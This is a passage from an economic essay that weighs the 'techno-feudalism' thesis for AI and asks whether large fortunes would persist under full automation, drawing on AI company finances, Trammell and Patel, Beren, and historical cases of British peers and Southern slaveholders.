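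Joel Kotkin, a conservative American writer on cities, applies the feudal comparison to AI in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026). He compares the heads of the technology companies to the barons who confronted King John at Runnymede in 1215. In his view, the existing giants largely own many of the AI companies and will remain dominant after the stock market bubble bursts because their other income is secure.

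### Income and power

All four authors claim that rent has overtaken profit as the main way to get rich, and that private owners now govern people in ways that only states should. The earl of Chester had both rent and power, since he collected a toll on grain and had a court to enforce it. But either can exist without the other. The owner of a valuable patent may collect rent without governing anybody, and a company that runs a government's computer systems may have great influence but earn only an ordinary return.

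Kotkin's article is mostly about power. His main evidence on wealth is that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each "worth more" than Italy or Canada, which presumably compares the total value of a company's shares, a measure of wealth, with a country's yearly output, a measure of income. Dean's claim is also largely about power. In a 2020 essay quoted in *Technofeudalism reviewed by Geert Lovink* (Lovink 2024), she wrote that force and domination had grown so strong in production that it no longer made sense to describe workers and employers as free and equal, "even as a governing fiction".

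According to the introduction to *How Big Tech Became Part of the State*, a debate between Morozov and Durand (2025), some people saw the same fusion of wealth and political power when technology billionaires attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Researchers can use company accounts and prices to test the claim about income, but they need separate evidence of political influence.

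### Whether heavy investment rules out rent

Morozov argues that technology companies behave like ordinary capitalists. A landlord who only collects rent does not need to spend money on research, but Alphabet's research budget rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion on research in 2020 and employed over a million people. In 2025 Morozov extended the argument to AI. As Durand (2025) summarises it in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to invest $320 billion in AI infrastructure that year, were fighting price wars, and sold cloud computing much as Siemens sells industrial equipment. Andrea Komlosy (2026), in *Rezension*, a review of the German edition of Varoufakis's book, likewise finds that data centres and profits underlie the cloud.

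Morozov also argues that a company with no workers need not be living on rent. An automated car wash employs nobody, yet it competes with other car washes and earns a profit as they do. Competition likewise left the owner of the 300-dollar machine described earlier with an ordinary return. So an AI company with few employees and enormous sales is not necessarily collecting rent.

Durand replies that feudal lords also spent heavily on fortifications, wars and feasts to outdo one another. He argues that technology companies' investment comes at the expense of the rest of the economy. He points out that net private investment in the euro area, Britain and the United States collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis and has not recovered, and that productivity growth has been falling since the mid-1990s. These trends are real, but they are weak evidence against the platforms, because productivity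 growth began to slow before Google or Facebook existed, and Durand acknowledges that inequality, finance and government policy also matter. His figures end in 2024, so they cover little of the AI boom.

Dean has a better answer to Morozov, which is that Uber spent billions of its investors' money on cheap rides and driver bonuses until it dominated a city, and then raised its fees. Investment can therefore be a way to obtain rent, just as a lord had to pay for a mill before he could make his tenants use it.

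To find the rent, an economist has to subtract both the company's expenses and the return its investors could earn elsewhere. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 billion dollars a year and spends 60 billion on wages, electricity, research and replacing worn-out equipment. Its buildings and machines are worth 200 billion, and investors could earn 10 percent on that money elsewhere, or 20 billion a year. The remaining 20 billion is rent, or a reward for unusual skill or luck. The research spending is evidence that the company is not idle, but an economist needs the last figure to judge whether it earns more than competition would allow.

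Part of the dispute is over the definition of rent. The American Affairs essay uses "rent" only for income from land, which nobody produces, and calls a monopolist's extra earnings profit. By that definition, Amazon's fees cannot be rent, however high they are. On a wider definition, rent is income from scarcity or control of access. Many monopolists, including Standard Oil, have collected rent in that sense, so the fact that a technology company collects it does not show that capitalism has ended.

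Doctorow suggests a test that avoids some of this confusion. Rent and profit have always existed side by side, he writes, and a society is feudal if the people who collect rent win when their interests conflict with those of people who earn profit. He imagines a café that goes bankrupt because a better one opens down the road, while its landlord can charge the next tenant more because the street has become popular. Doctorow thinks rent collectors now usually win. His evidence is mostly examples, such as firms that make nothing and sue manufacturers over dubious patents, which show that rent collectors sometimes win but not how often.

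### Leaving a platform and leaving a lord

A serf who left his lord's estate without permission broke the law, whereas an Amazon customer can close the account in a few minutes. Durand replies that people lose a great deal by leaving a platform. The American Affairs essay rejects the thesis but accepts that "just log off" is not a complete answer. Its example is a farmer who can't repair his own John Deere tractor because the manufacturer has locked the software.

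Still, a cost of leaving differs from a ban on leaving because it limits what a platform can take. Suppose a shop earns 50,000 dollars a year after fees by selling through a marketplace, and could earn 42,000 by selling elsewhere. The marketplace can raise its fees by up to 8,000 before the owner does better to leave. If other outlets close and the shop could earn only 20,000 elsewhere, the marketplace can raise its fees by up to 30,000. A lord whose tenants could not leave was limited only by what they needed to live and how much they would resist.

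The claim that AI and platform companies collect feudal rents is more convincing for some people than for others. Someone who finds a search engine annoying can switch to another at once. App makers have fewer choices, because Apple and Google both take 30 percent of their sales, according to Doctorow. The indebted drivers Dean describes are probably worse off still, though they can usually sell their cars. The law can also protect them. Dean reports that in February 2021 a court in London rejected Uber's claim that its drivers were independent contractors.

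The closest modern parallel to serfdom concerns employees, not users. Doctorow reports that the American chain PetSmart demanded $5,500 from dog groomers who left within two years, supposedly to pay for their training. AI engineers, by contrast, are freer to leave. Many work in California, which does not enforce contracts that forbid working for a rival, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

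### Margins and rivals in the AI industry

If AI companies were collecting something like a feudal rent, their margins would stay high for years, customers would find it expensive to switch, and people would depend on a single supplier for their livelihood, as a villein family depended on its lord for land.

The companies that sell AI models do not have high margins yet. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) describes a securities filing in which Anthropic reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, or about three cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic had made an operating profit in the previous quarter. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is more than thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter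 rate. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reports a larger loss at OpenAI, $10.9 billion on an adjusted operating basis, so the company spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

These losses don't prove that the companies will never collect rent, because Uber also lost money while driving out competitors. But that strategy works only if competitors leave the market, and in 2026 they were not leaving. On October 28 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of model quality. By November 17 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which did about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at roughly half the cost per task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single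 score, found in November that Fable 5.2 had beaten an OpenAI model's record and that Astra had then roughly tied Fable 5.2.

Companies also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading models, but they still limit what the leading companies can charge, as the free model did in the earlier example. *Russell's Teapot* (Servaas Storm, 2026) describes a growing price war and AI companies that cannot recover their rising costs.

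Varoufakis (2026), in *Can we escape AI slavery*, says that companies earn only precarious profits from selling AI, because a start-up such as China's DeepSeek can wipe out those profits overnight. He predicts that firms that sell AI will perish unless they start collecting cloud rents, which means using AI to steer customers and lock them in, as Amazon does. In a Czech newspaper column, *Umělá inteligence a iluze produktivity* (Varufakis, 2026, the Czech spelling of his name), he adds that AI will sharply reduce total wages and the profit rate of ordinary capitalist companies.

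Losses at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore contradict the view that selling access to a model is already a feudal rent, but they don't contradict Varoufakis. His prediction would gain support if platforms that use AI to guide purchases raised their fees without losing their sellers. So far, companies that sell AI have survived and grown very quickly, though investors are paying for part of that growth.

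### Switching and dependence on suppliers

There is less direct evidence about switching, but the companies' revenues suggest that customers are not tied to one supplier. In one year OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled, but Anthropic's rose from less than half of OpenAI's to more than OpenAI's. The comparison exaggerates the change, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not. New customers may also account for most of the change, since the figures don't show how many people left one company for the other. Even so, OpenAI's early lead clearly didn't let it keep the market to itself.

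Switching AI suppliers is probably most expensive for a company that has built its own procedures around one supplier's tools. A programmer who sends requests to a model can often redirect them to a rival and check whether the answers are still good enough, but a bank that has connected an AI agent to its customer records has to repeat its security checks and retrain staff. If many businesses come to depend on one system in this way, its owner could raise the price by up to the cost of switching, even if several rivals are equally good.

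AI companies depend on suppliers that look more like Doctorow's landlord than they do. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. New Left Review's *After AI* reports that OpenAI was spending almost twice as much on Microsoft's cloud service as it earned. According to its accounts, the chip maker Nvidia kept about 75 percent of its revenue after the direct cost of its products in the year to January 2025, up from about 57 percent two years earlier. One would expect margins to rise like this when customers compete for a scarce input. But these margins are calculated before research costs, and a few good years do not show that the scarcity will last.

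Some of the suppliers' gains also depend on how well their customers do. Michael Roberts, a Marxist economist, notes that Alphabet reported an 82 percent rise in cloud revenue, but that more than two-thirds of its earnings in the same results came from $77 billion in paper gains on its Anthropic shares. New Left Review describes Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. This differs from feudal rent, because a medieval lord did not lend his tenants the money to pay their dues. If investors stop financing the AI companies' losses, the suppliers will lose sales and their shares in those companies will lose value.

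Few people depend on a single AI company for their livelihood. Some Uber drivers and Amazon merchants depend heavily on one platform, but a freelance translator who uses one company's model can switch to another's next month. Dependence could grow if most jobs required access to an AI system that only one or two companies could supply, which would put workers in the position of the Chester townspeople.

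### Stiefenhofer's model of AGI

Pascal Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, tries to put the thesis into mathematics. In his model, an economy produces goods with human labour, AGI labour, human-owned capital and AGI-owned capital. Each is paid its marginal product. His "power shift" index is the share of all income that goes to AGI:

S = (income of AGI labour + income of AGI-owned capital) / total income

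An index of 0.3 means that AGI labour and capital earn 30 percent of everything. Stiefenhofer calculates it for several production functions, which are formulas that connect inputs to output. The first is a standard one called Cobb-Douglas:

Q = A × L^α × M^β × K^γ × N^δ

Q is output, A is the general level of productivity, L is human labour, M is AGI labour, K is human-owned capital and N is AGI-owned capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input.

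Stiefenhofer concludes that this formula illustrates a gradual shift of economic power away from humans. But the quantities in the index cancel, leaving (β + δ) / (α + β + γ + δ). Suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.2, γ is 0.3 and δ is 0.1. AGI's share of income is then 30 percent, and it stays at 30 percent even if companies build a thousand times as many AI systems. Doubling AGI labour raises output by about 15 percent, and human wages rise by the same proportion. The shift happens only if the exponents change, and the model does not explain why they would. Stiefenhofer also rescales the index by dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest values, which is zero here because the index is constant.

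His linear formula, in which AGI can fully replace people, does produce a shift. Suppose human workers add 60 to output, human-owned capital adds 40 and AGI adds 100. The index is 50 percent. If AGI's contribution grows to 9,900, the index reaches 99 percent and the human share falls to 1 percent. But humans become no poorer. The workers still earn 60, because nothing in this formula lowers the value of an hour of human work.

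Neither case has any feudal features. Nobody in the model can charge for access, customers have no supplier to leave, and the equations omit the cost of supplying each input, so they cannot separate rent from other income. Stiefenhofer discusses a small elite that controls AGI, but only in the text around the equations. The index would be 99 percent whether one family owned every AI system or every person on Earth held an equal share.

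## Whether fortunes last under automation

Even if capital receives a high share of income, who is rich depends on who owns it when machines take over the work, and on whether those owners and their heirs can keep it. History has been used to support two opposite forecasts. In one, large fortunes tend to outgrow everything else, so the people who are richest when automation arrives end up with nearly all wealth. In the other, the richest could lose their position, as the landed aristocracy did despite owning most of the capital before the Industrial Revolution.

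### When saving by the rich raises wages

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that, without strong redistribution, inequality grows from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. He reasoned that the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future.

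They think he was wrong because capital has mostly complemented labour. A second hammer is nearly useless to a carpenter who already has one, but it makes another carpenter worth hiring. Suppose a country has capital worth 300 that earns 10 percent a year, so owners receive 30, and workers earn 70. The owners save until their capital has doubled to 600. There are too few workers to make good use of all the new equipment, so the return falls to 4 percent and the owners receive 24. If total output has risen from 100 to 115, the workers now earn 91. The owners' saving has reduced capital's share of income from 30 to 21 percent.

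Now suppose machines can do everything the workers can. Each additional machine is then as useful as the last, so the return stays at 10 percent. When capital doubles, the owners' income rises from 30 to 60 while the workers still earn 70. After ten doublings the owners receive 30,720 and the workers 70, or about 0.2 percent of the total. This happens even if nobody collects rent. The ordinary 10 percent return that competition left the owner of the 300-dollar machine is enough, as long as it does not fall when machines multiply.

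The evidence that capital complemented labour in the past is fairly strong. The capital share in rich countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 percent, which would be unlikely if machines could freely replace workers. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. Piketty's main evidence to the contrary came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century. Both had unusually little capital then, which should have raised the capital share if capital and labour were complements, but the share dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that governments heavily regulated capital in those years, and that the anomaly disappears in a calculation that excludes housing and properly accounts for wear and prices.

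The economist Brian Albrecht, quoted in *Dos Capital*, objects that capital's share will never reach 100 percent because machines wear out. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips, the kind that run AI, lose about 30 percent of their value a year. At that rate, if a million dollars' worth of equipment produces only 250,000 dollars' worth of new equipment a year, its owners can't replace what wears out. The forecast therefore requires machines that can, without human help, build more than they use up. Full automation would probably meet this condition, but partial automation might not.

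### Who owns capital now

Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient of US income, before redistribution, at 0.42 and that of wealth at 0.75. The wealth figure is uncertain, and an earlier version of their essay gave 0.83, from a report that the bank UBS has since taken offline. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, income would be as unequal as wealth, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75. The highest income Gini coefficient that any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

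But people hold different mixes of assets. Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture that could hold solar panels.

Company shares are more likely to gain from automation, and far fewer people own them in any quantity. In 2023 American households held publicly traded shares as follows:

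| Households by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 54% |
| Next 9 percent | 39% |
| Next 40 percent | 6% |
| Poorer half | 1% |

If the households within each group held equal amounts, the Gini coefficient would be 0.9. Holdings among the richest 1 percent are presumably very unequal too, so Trammell and Patel think the true figure is well above 0.9. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans held no shares.

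Private companies, whose shares do not trade on an exchange, belong to an even smaller group. Founders, early employees and large investors own most of them. Their portion of US nonfinancial corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel connect the rise to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. A small saver can't investigate a company's secret software and will pay less for the company's shares than a large investor who can, so the company has less reason to sell to the public.

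Capital income is scarce outside the United States too. In Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?*, the economist Branko Milanovic reports that almost 60 percent of households in the United States receive practically no cash income from capital. The share is over 70 percent in other advanced countries, and about half even in Norway, South Korea and China, where ownership is most widespread. He leaves out the homes people live in, which yield no cash.

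The economist Gabriel Zucman estimates that 19 households gained 1.8 trillion dollars in two years, or about 95 billion each, according to a *New York Times* essay by Jennifer Harris quoted in New Savanna's *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?* (2026). Much of that gain presumably came from rising share prices, which can fall again.

Krugman (2026), in *The New Inequality*, argues that concentrated ownership of capital has replaced the rewards of education as the main source of rising inequality. AI could speed up this change even where it helps the lowest-paid workers most. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average and by around 30 percent among the less experienced. Such an assistant narrows the gap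 among workers but not the gap between workers and owners. If wages become a small part of all income, making them more equal will do little to reduce overall inequality.

### How a gap in ownership could keep growing

Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation the income Gini coefficient would settle at a very high level, perhaps 0.95, if everybody paid the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same share of income and earned the same return. They offer 0.95 as an illustration rather than a calculated estimate. They expect saving rates and returns to keep differing between people, in which case inequality would not settle at any level.

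If two families each start with 1 million dollars and earn 20 percent a year, but one reinvests everything and the other spends half its income, the first fortune grows by 20 percent a year and the second by 10 percent. After 30 years the first family has 237 million dollars, about 13.6 times the second family's 17.4 million. The second family is still rich, and by then spends about 1.6 million a year. Small differences in behaviour matter much more when fortunes grow fast. At a return of 5 percent, the same habits would leave the first family only about twice as rich as the second.

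In an economy with wages, a family that wastes its fortune can start again, because the children can find jobs and save. Trammell and Patel point out that this stops being possible when nearly all income comes from capital. A family that had spent everything could then save only from gifts or public payments.

The rich earn higher returns partly because investing has fixed costs. If properly investigating a start-up costs a million dollars, that is a thousandth of a billion-dollar fund but all of a million-dollar one. A family earning 20 percent a year on such investments would have about 3.6 times as much after 30 years as an equally thrifty family earning 15 percent. AI could reduce this advantage by making it cheap to assess companies or pool small savings. Trammell and Patel accept that the outcome is uncertain, but they find it hard to imagine poor people ever earning more on their savings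 than rich people.

Rich families can also limit what their heirs spend. In a family trust, trustees hold the property and the heirs receive money from it, but have no right to spend it all. Trammell and Patel expect such arrangements to spread once people realise that a lost fortune is lost for good. Charitable foundations could also grow very large. American law requires them to pay out at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 20 percent a year would still grow quickly.

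Today a young person without rich parents can build up capital by saving from a salary. If automation eliminated salaries, children would depend on what their parents gave them and when. If people also lived much longer and passed on their money only at death, an heir might be poor for most of a lifetime and very rich at the end of it.

Some of today's rich would fall behind because they would take too much risk. Suppose an investment triples the money in it half of the time and otherwise loses all of it. Someone who stakes a whole fortune on it every year has one chance in 1,024 of having anything left after ten years. Someone who stakes a quarter each year typically gains about 6 percent a year. A quarter is the stake given by the Kelly rule, a formula for making a fortune grow fastest in the long run. According to Trammell and Patel, if everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities,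 people who invest roughly by this rule almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

The same reasoning applies to countries. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines made their underused workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that if machines no longer need workers, each country's income per person will stay roughly proportional to the capital it starts with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, and foreigners own about half of those in South Africa.

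In a milder version of the forecast, the ranking of fortunes would stay fixed. Scott Alexander discusses this possibility in the Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. If everyone has equally good AI advisers, everyone earns the same return and no one overtakes anyone else. Alexander doubts this. If early returns were a thousandfold a year and everyone received a basic income of 50,000 dollars, a person who saved half of one payment would have 25 million dollars a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would have nothing. Those returns are unrealistic, but even at ordinary ones, people who began with equal wealth would become unequal if they saved different amounts.

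People who expected such an outcome would have a reason to compete for wealth beforehand. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this competition. In the model, AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives, and each household receives AI labour in proportion to its wealth that day. Households therefore save more in advance, but since they all do so, none gains an advantage and all consume less. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition. The model probably exaggerates the effect because it keeps the total amount of AI labour fixed, whereas in reality people could buy newly built machines later.

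### How the landed aristocracy lost its lead

Beren also assumes that people own all the capital when AI takes over the work, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held almost all capital and controlled politics. Canals, railways and factories needed enormous investment, so landowners were in the best position to finance and own industry. Yet by Beren's account, they became a minor force in the economy within one or two centuries.

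Part of the explanation is that the valuable kind of capital changed. A farm yielded about the same every year and no landlord could make more land, but a manufacturer could use the profits of one mill to build another. Many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested until they were richer than the local lord. Beren expects AI to create equally new kinds of capital, whose value today's owners may not recognise in time.

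A landlord could in theory have protected himself by buying a share of everything. Index funds are the modern version of this, but they hold only companies that are already large and publicly traded. If a start-up grows in value from $10 million to $10 billion before it sells shares to the public, its founders and early backers get a thousandfold gain, and the fund gets only the gains that come afterwards. Some new companies need so little outside money that they never offer investors much of a share.

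Some new wealth also goes to people other than the existing owners, which Beren calls leakage. Suppose a field beside a stream earns its owner 10 pounds a year as pasture, and a cotton mill on the site would earn 500. The landlord knows cattle but not cotton, and his neighbours also own streams, so he lets the field for 15 pounds. The mill owner keeps the other 485. To capture all new wealth, owners would have to know what each opportunity was worth to each newcomer and be able to charge exactly that.

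Old owners can lose much of their share of wealth even if newcomers take only a little in each round of growth, but the speed of the loss depends on whether newcomers take from all capital or only from new capital. If newcomers take 1 percent of all capital each round, the old owners' share is multiplied by 0.99 every time, and after 70 rounds they hold about half. If total capital doubles each round and newcomers take 1 percent of only the new half, the old owners lose 0.5 percent of their share per round. Their share would then take about 138 doublings to halve, more than any plausible economy would go through. The table assumes ten doublings, which is roughly a thousandfold increase and would take about 38 years at 20 percent growth a year.

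| Part of new wealth that newcomers take | Old owners' share after ten doublings | Old owners' wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 25% | 26% | 269 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

Beren guesses, without giving a source, that existing owners today probably capture less than half of all new value. If so, they would own only a small share of the economy after a few decades of very fast growth, though Beren accepts that they would still be far richer than before. Beren's forecast therefore differs from Trammell and Patel's less about living standards than about who would own most of the economy.

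Beren adds that shareholders have little control over managers even now, because shareholders with hundreds of holdings do not know each company as its managers do. If AI systems ran companies that people could not understand, human owners might keep legal ownership long after they had stopped making decisions.

### How long British landed fortunes lasted

British records only partly fit Beren's account. According to the historian Evans, a national survey in 1873, about a century after the first cotton mills, found that 7,000 of the United Kingdom's 32 million people owned over 80 percent of its land. Land was becoming a smaller part of the country's wealth, but the landowners had not lost their land.

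*A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) traces the wealth of 3,074 hereditary peers through probate records, the official valuations of what people leave when they die. Historians had usually dated the aristocracy's decline from the 1870s, when farm prices collapsed. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value by the early twentieth century, yet the peers' personal fortunes grew faster than prices and kept pace with output per person. Their fortunes began to decline only with the men who took their titles shortly after the First World War.

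Britain's top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40 percent in 1920 and reached 80 percent after the Second World War. The richest 1 percent of Britons owned about 70 percent of the country's wealth around 1900 but less than 20 percent in the early 1980s. The peers' fortunes fell roughly in step with those of other rich people. Bond and Morton conclude that the peers lost ground because they were rich, and that owning land had little to do with it. Even so, the typical peer left an estate worth more than a million pounds in 2018 money in every decade of the study.

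Some of the titled people in these figures were newcomers. The companion article, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), finds that the businessmen who received new peerages were much wealthier than the older landed peers, and that their money hid a decline between the wars. It dates the serious decline to the Second World War. Both articles leave out land and money that families had placed in trusts, so the families were richer than the records show. In the 1990s, estates of more than 1,000 acres still covered perhaps a third of Britain, compared with more than half of it a century earlier.

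Beren is right that newcomers joined the old owners and often outranked them, but industry alone didn't ruin the old owners. Large fortunes survived more than a century of industrial growth, then shrank during a period of wars and heavy taxation. Piketty thought such shocks were necessary to interrupt inequality, and Trammell and Patel treat a progressive tax on capital as essentially the only remedy that would work after automation.

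Property law helped the old families last that long. Primogeniture, the custom of leaving the land to the eldest son, kept it from being split up. An entail fixed in advance who would inherit. From the mid-seventeenth century to the end of the nineteenth, lawyers usually combined the two in a "strict settlement". Its purpose, according to *Excepting the Aristocratical* in the London Review of Books, was to stop the apparent owner from selling the land.

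Under a family settlement, according to the University of Nottingham, the landowner transferred the estate to trustees and kept only the right to its income for life. The settlement named the next heir, normally his eldest son, and set out what younger sons and the women of the family would receive. The landowner could not sell without the agreement of the heirs and trustees. In 1736 the courts ruled that ownership could not remain uncertain for longer than one lifetime plus 21 years, so no family could tie up land for ever. The arrangement lasted for centuries only because each generation agreed to renew it, usually by breaking the old entail and signing a new one when the eldest son came of age or married.

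The gain from keeping an estate whole depended on how fast wealth grew. A fortune that earns 3 percent a year, with all earnings reinvested, grows to 2.4 times its size in 30 years. If four children divide it, each gets about 60 percent of what the parent started with, and after three generations each heir has 22 percent of the original fortune. If one heir took everything in each generation, the fortune would be 14 times its original size after the same 90 years. At a 20 percent return, each of four children would inherit 59 times what the parent started with. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, still thinks it is premature to dismiss the effect of large families, because artificial wombs and robot nannies might let a rich person have thousands of children. He doubts that this would matter much, though, since other rich people would not split their fortunes.

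The settlements also disadvantaged the families. Bogart and Richardson (2009) compiled the Acts of Parliament that landowners obtained between 1660 and 1830 to use or sell property in ways their settlements prevented. The trusts that Trammell and Patel expect would restrain heirs from spending but could leave trustees free to change investments. With that freedom, a trust would preserve a fortune much better than a settlement when new industries are emerging. A trust that had to keep its shares in one AI company would be closer to a settled estate, and would do badly if another company's model replaced that company's.

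### Slaveholders' families after 1865

The American South is a harsher test of whether fortunes last, because emancipation destroyed one form of capital all at once. Former owners of enslaved people received no compensation outside the District of Columbia. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38 percent at the median and by 75 percent at the 90th percentile.

Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, asked whether the loss passed to the next generations. They compared households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in enslaved people. Because it is hard to match every person across censuses, one of their methods used surnames. Barksdale, for example, was a common name among slaveholders in its county, but Bentley was not.

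In the 2019 working paper, slaveholders had about 38 percent less wealth in 1870 than other households that had been equally rich before the war. If the loss had passed from father to son in the usual proportion, the sons in the surname comparison would still have been 5 to 8 percent behind in 1900, but there was no clear gap. The published article concludes that the sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900 and that the grandsons had completely caught up by 1940.

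The recovery is relative to other rich white Southerners, and the evidence for it is imprecise. The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the economists estimated it from each man's occupation and where he lived. This method would make a planter's son look as rich as a neighbour who farmed more land. The recovering families and the Southerners they are compared with also stayed poorer than Northerners who had been just as wealthy in 1860. About a quarter of this larger regional loss remained among the sons in 1900.

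Ager and colleagues think social connections explain the recovery best. Sons of former slaveholders tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less, and relatives helped one another into new businesses and office jobs. Skill in managing plantations is a less likely explanation, because sons also recovered in towns and in counties that grew little cotton.

The families had also kept their land. During and after the war there were proposals to divide the large estates among freed people, but by 1866 the chance had passed. Southern states then passed laws that restricted freed people's movement and gave landowners priority in collecting debts from their tenants. Freed people, whose work had produced much of the wealth, therefore began their freedom with almost no capital, among families who still had land and influence.

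Automation might leave rich families their connections but eliminate the jobs that made those connections useful. A family that lost one asset could then not rebuild its fortune through a son's law practice. It might still rebuild through friends who let it invest early in a private company and earn the kind of privileged return Trammell and Patel have in mind.

### Whether newcomers can own new firms

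The two forecasts differ on who will own the next successful company. Young firms produce a large part of each year's growth, often by taking customers from older ones, and today some of the gain goes to founders and early employees who were not rich before. Trammell and Patel agree that this limits inherited wealth, but they expect the limit to disappear when "the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down".

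Suppose a new company grows to be worth 1 billion dollars. If a human founder keeps 30 percent, 300 million dollars goes to a newcomer. If an investment fund owns the AI system that had the idea and runs the company, the fund can keep the whole billion. If the AI system could instead legally hold a stake, it would be the newcomer, and the human share would shrink as in the earlier table. So Beren is right if AI systems can accumulate property for themselves, and Trammell and Patel are right if AI systems remain property.

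If capable AI founders were cheap to hire, a human newcomer with a good idea and 10,000 dollars might still build a large firm. But a richer rival could hire a thousand such founders to try a thousand ideas, including that one. Newcomers with little money would do well in industries where a firm can grow from its early profits, and badly where it must first pay for chips or power stations.

The AI industry shows both tendencies. Anthropic was a start-up a few years ago and is now one of the leading AI companies. But Alphabet, already one of the world's richest companies, owns shares in Anthropic and has gained a great deal from their rise. Anyone who held Alphabet shares through a pension fund received a small part of that gain, so index funds can have some indirect exposure to private companies.

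Most people who joined the owning class in recent decades did so without founding a business. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, Milanović and Gilman (2026) discuss the political theorist James Burnham, who predicted in 1941 that managers would displace capitalists. Managers did gain power, but they used their high salaries to become capitalists. Milanović uses the term *homoploutia* for when the same people have both high wages and large amounts of capital. About 30 percent of Americans in the top tenth by wages are also in the top tenth by income from capital, and people in both groups make up about 3 percent of the population. In Mexico they make up less than 1 percent, because most rich people there do not work for a salary and well-paid doctors own too little capital to qualify.

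The magazine Internazionale, which published the Italian edition as *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, sums up their forecast as the end of a forty-year balance in which the same people held the best jobs and received much of the financial income. If AI does the work of lawyers and executives, a talented person without property will no longer be able to use a salary to buy shares. This supports Trammell and Patel's view that social mobility will fade. But Burnham's managers also gained ownership by running things that others owned, which is closer to Beren's worry about AI systems that run companies for distant shareholders.

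In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects more to the argument's premises than to its logic. He agrees that the richest and most patient savers end up with almost everything if people remain the main owners of capital, can still invest sensibly alongside far more capable machines, and can rely on the law to protect claims of any size. He sees no reason to expect all three conditions to hold, and he doubts that the result would be terrible if they did. He argues that a person with a safe and very comfortable income has little reason to mind that somebody else owns a galaxy, except that great wealth can buy power.

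Several people he quotes are blunter about property. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, compares a human title deed in a world of superintelligent machines to a crayon note waved at the sea. Oliver Habryka, another critic, points out that ownership has not reliably survived changes this large in the past. The South in 1865 supports him only in part, since the planters lost their legal claim to people within a few years but kept their claim to the land.

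## Whether the powerful still share when they no longer need workers

Under full automation, people who own no capital could live only on what the owners or the state gave them. Powerful people have shared on a large scale before. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the ruling classes of western Europe gave poorer men the vote, and governments went on to use taxes to pay for schools, pensions and unemployment insurance. Many economists argue that the rich shared because they needed other people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and because they feared a revolt.

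A strike shows why an owner who depends on workers shares with them. Suppose a mill owner makes 100 pounds a day from his workers' labour, and they stop work to demand a rise that would cost him 20 pounds a day. He loses 100 pounds each day he refuses, so he does better to give in. If he could bring in machines that did the same work at the same cost, refusing would cost him nothing, and the workers would have to rely on his goodwill.

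### Lords, rowers and soldiers

Medieval lords depended on peasants, and kings depended on lords. According to Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, lords protected peasants in return for their labour, because they specialised in violence and could not grow their own food. Kings granted lords land in return for armed men in wartime. Peasants got a poor bargain, since much of the danger came from other lords and villeins (unfree peasants) could not refuse the protection. But a lord whose peasants starved or fled lost his income, so he had some reason to look after them.

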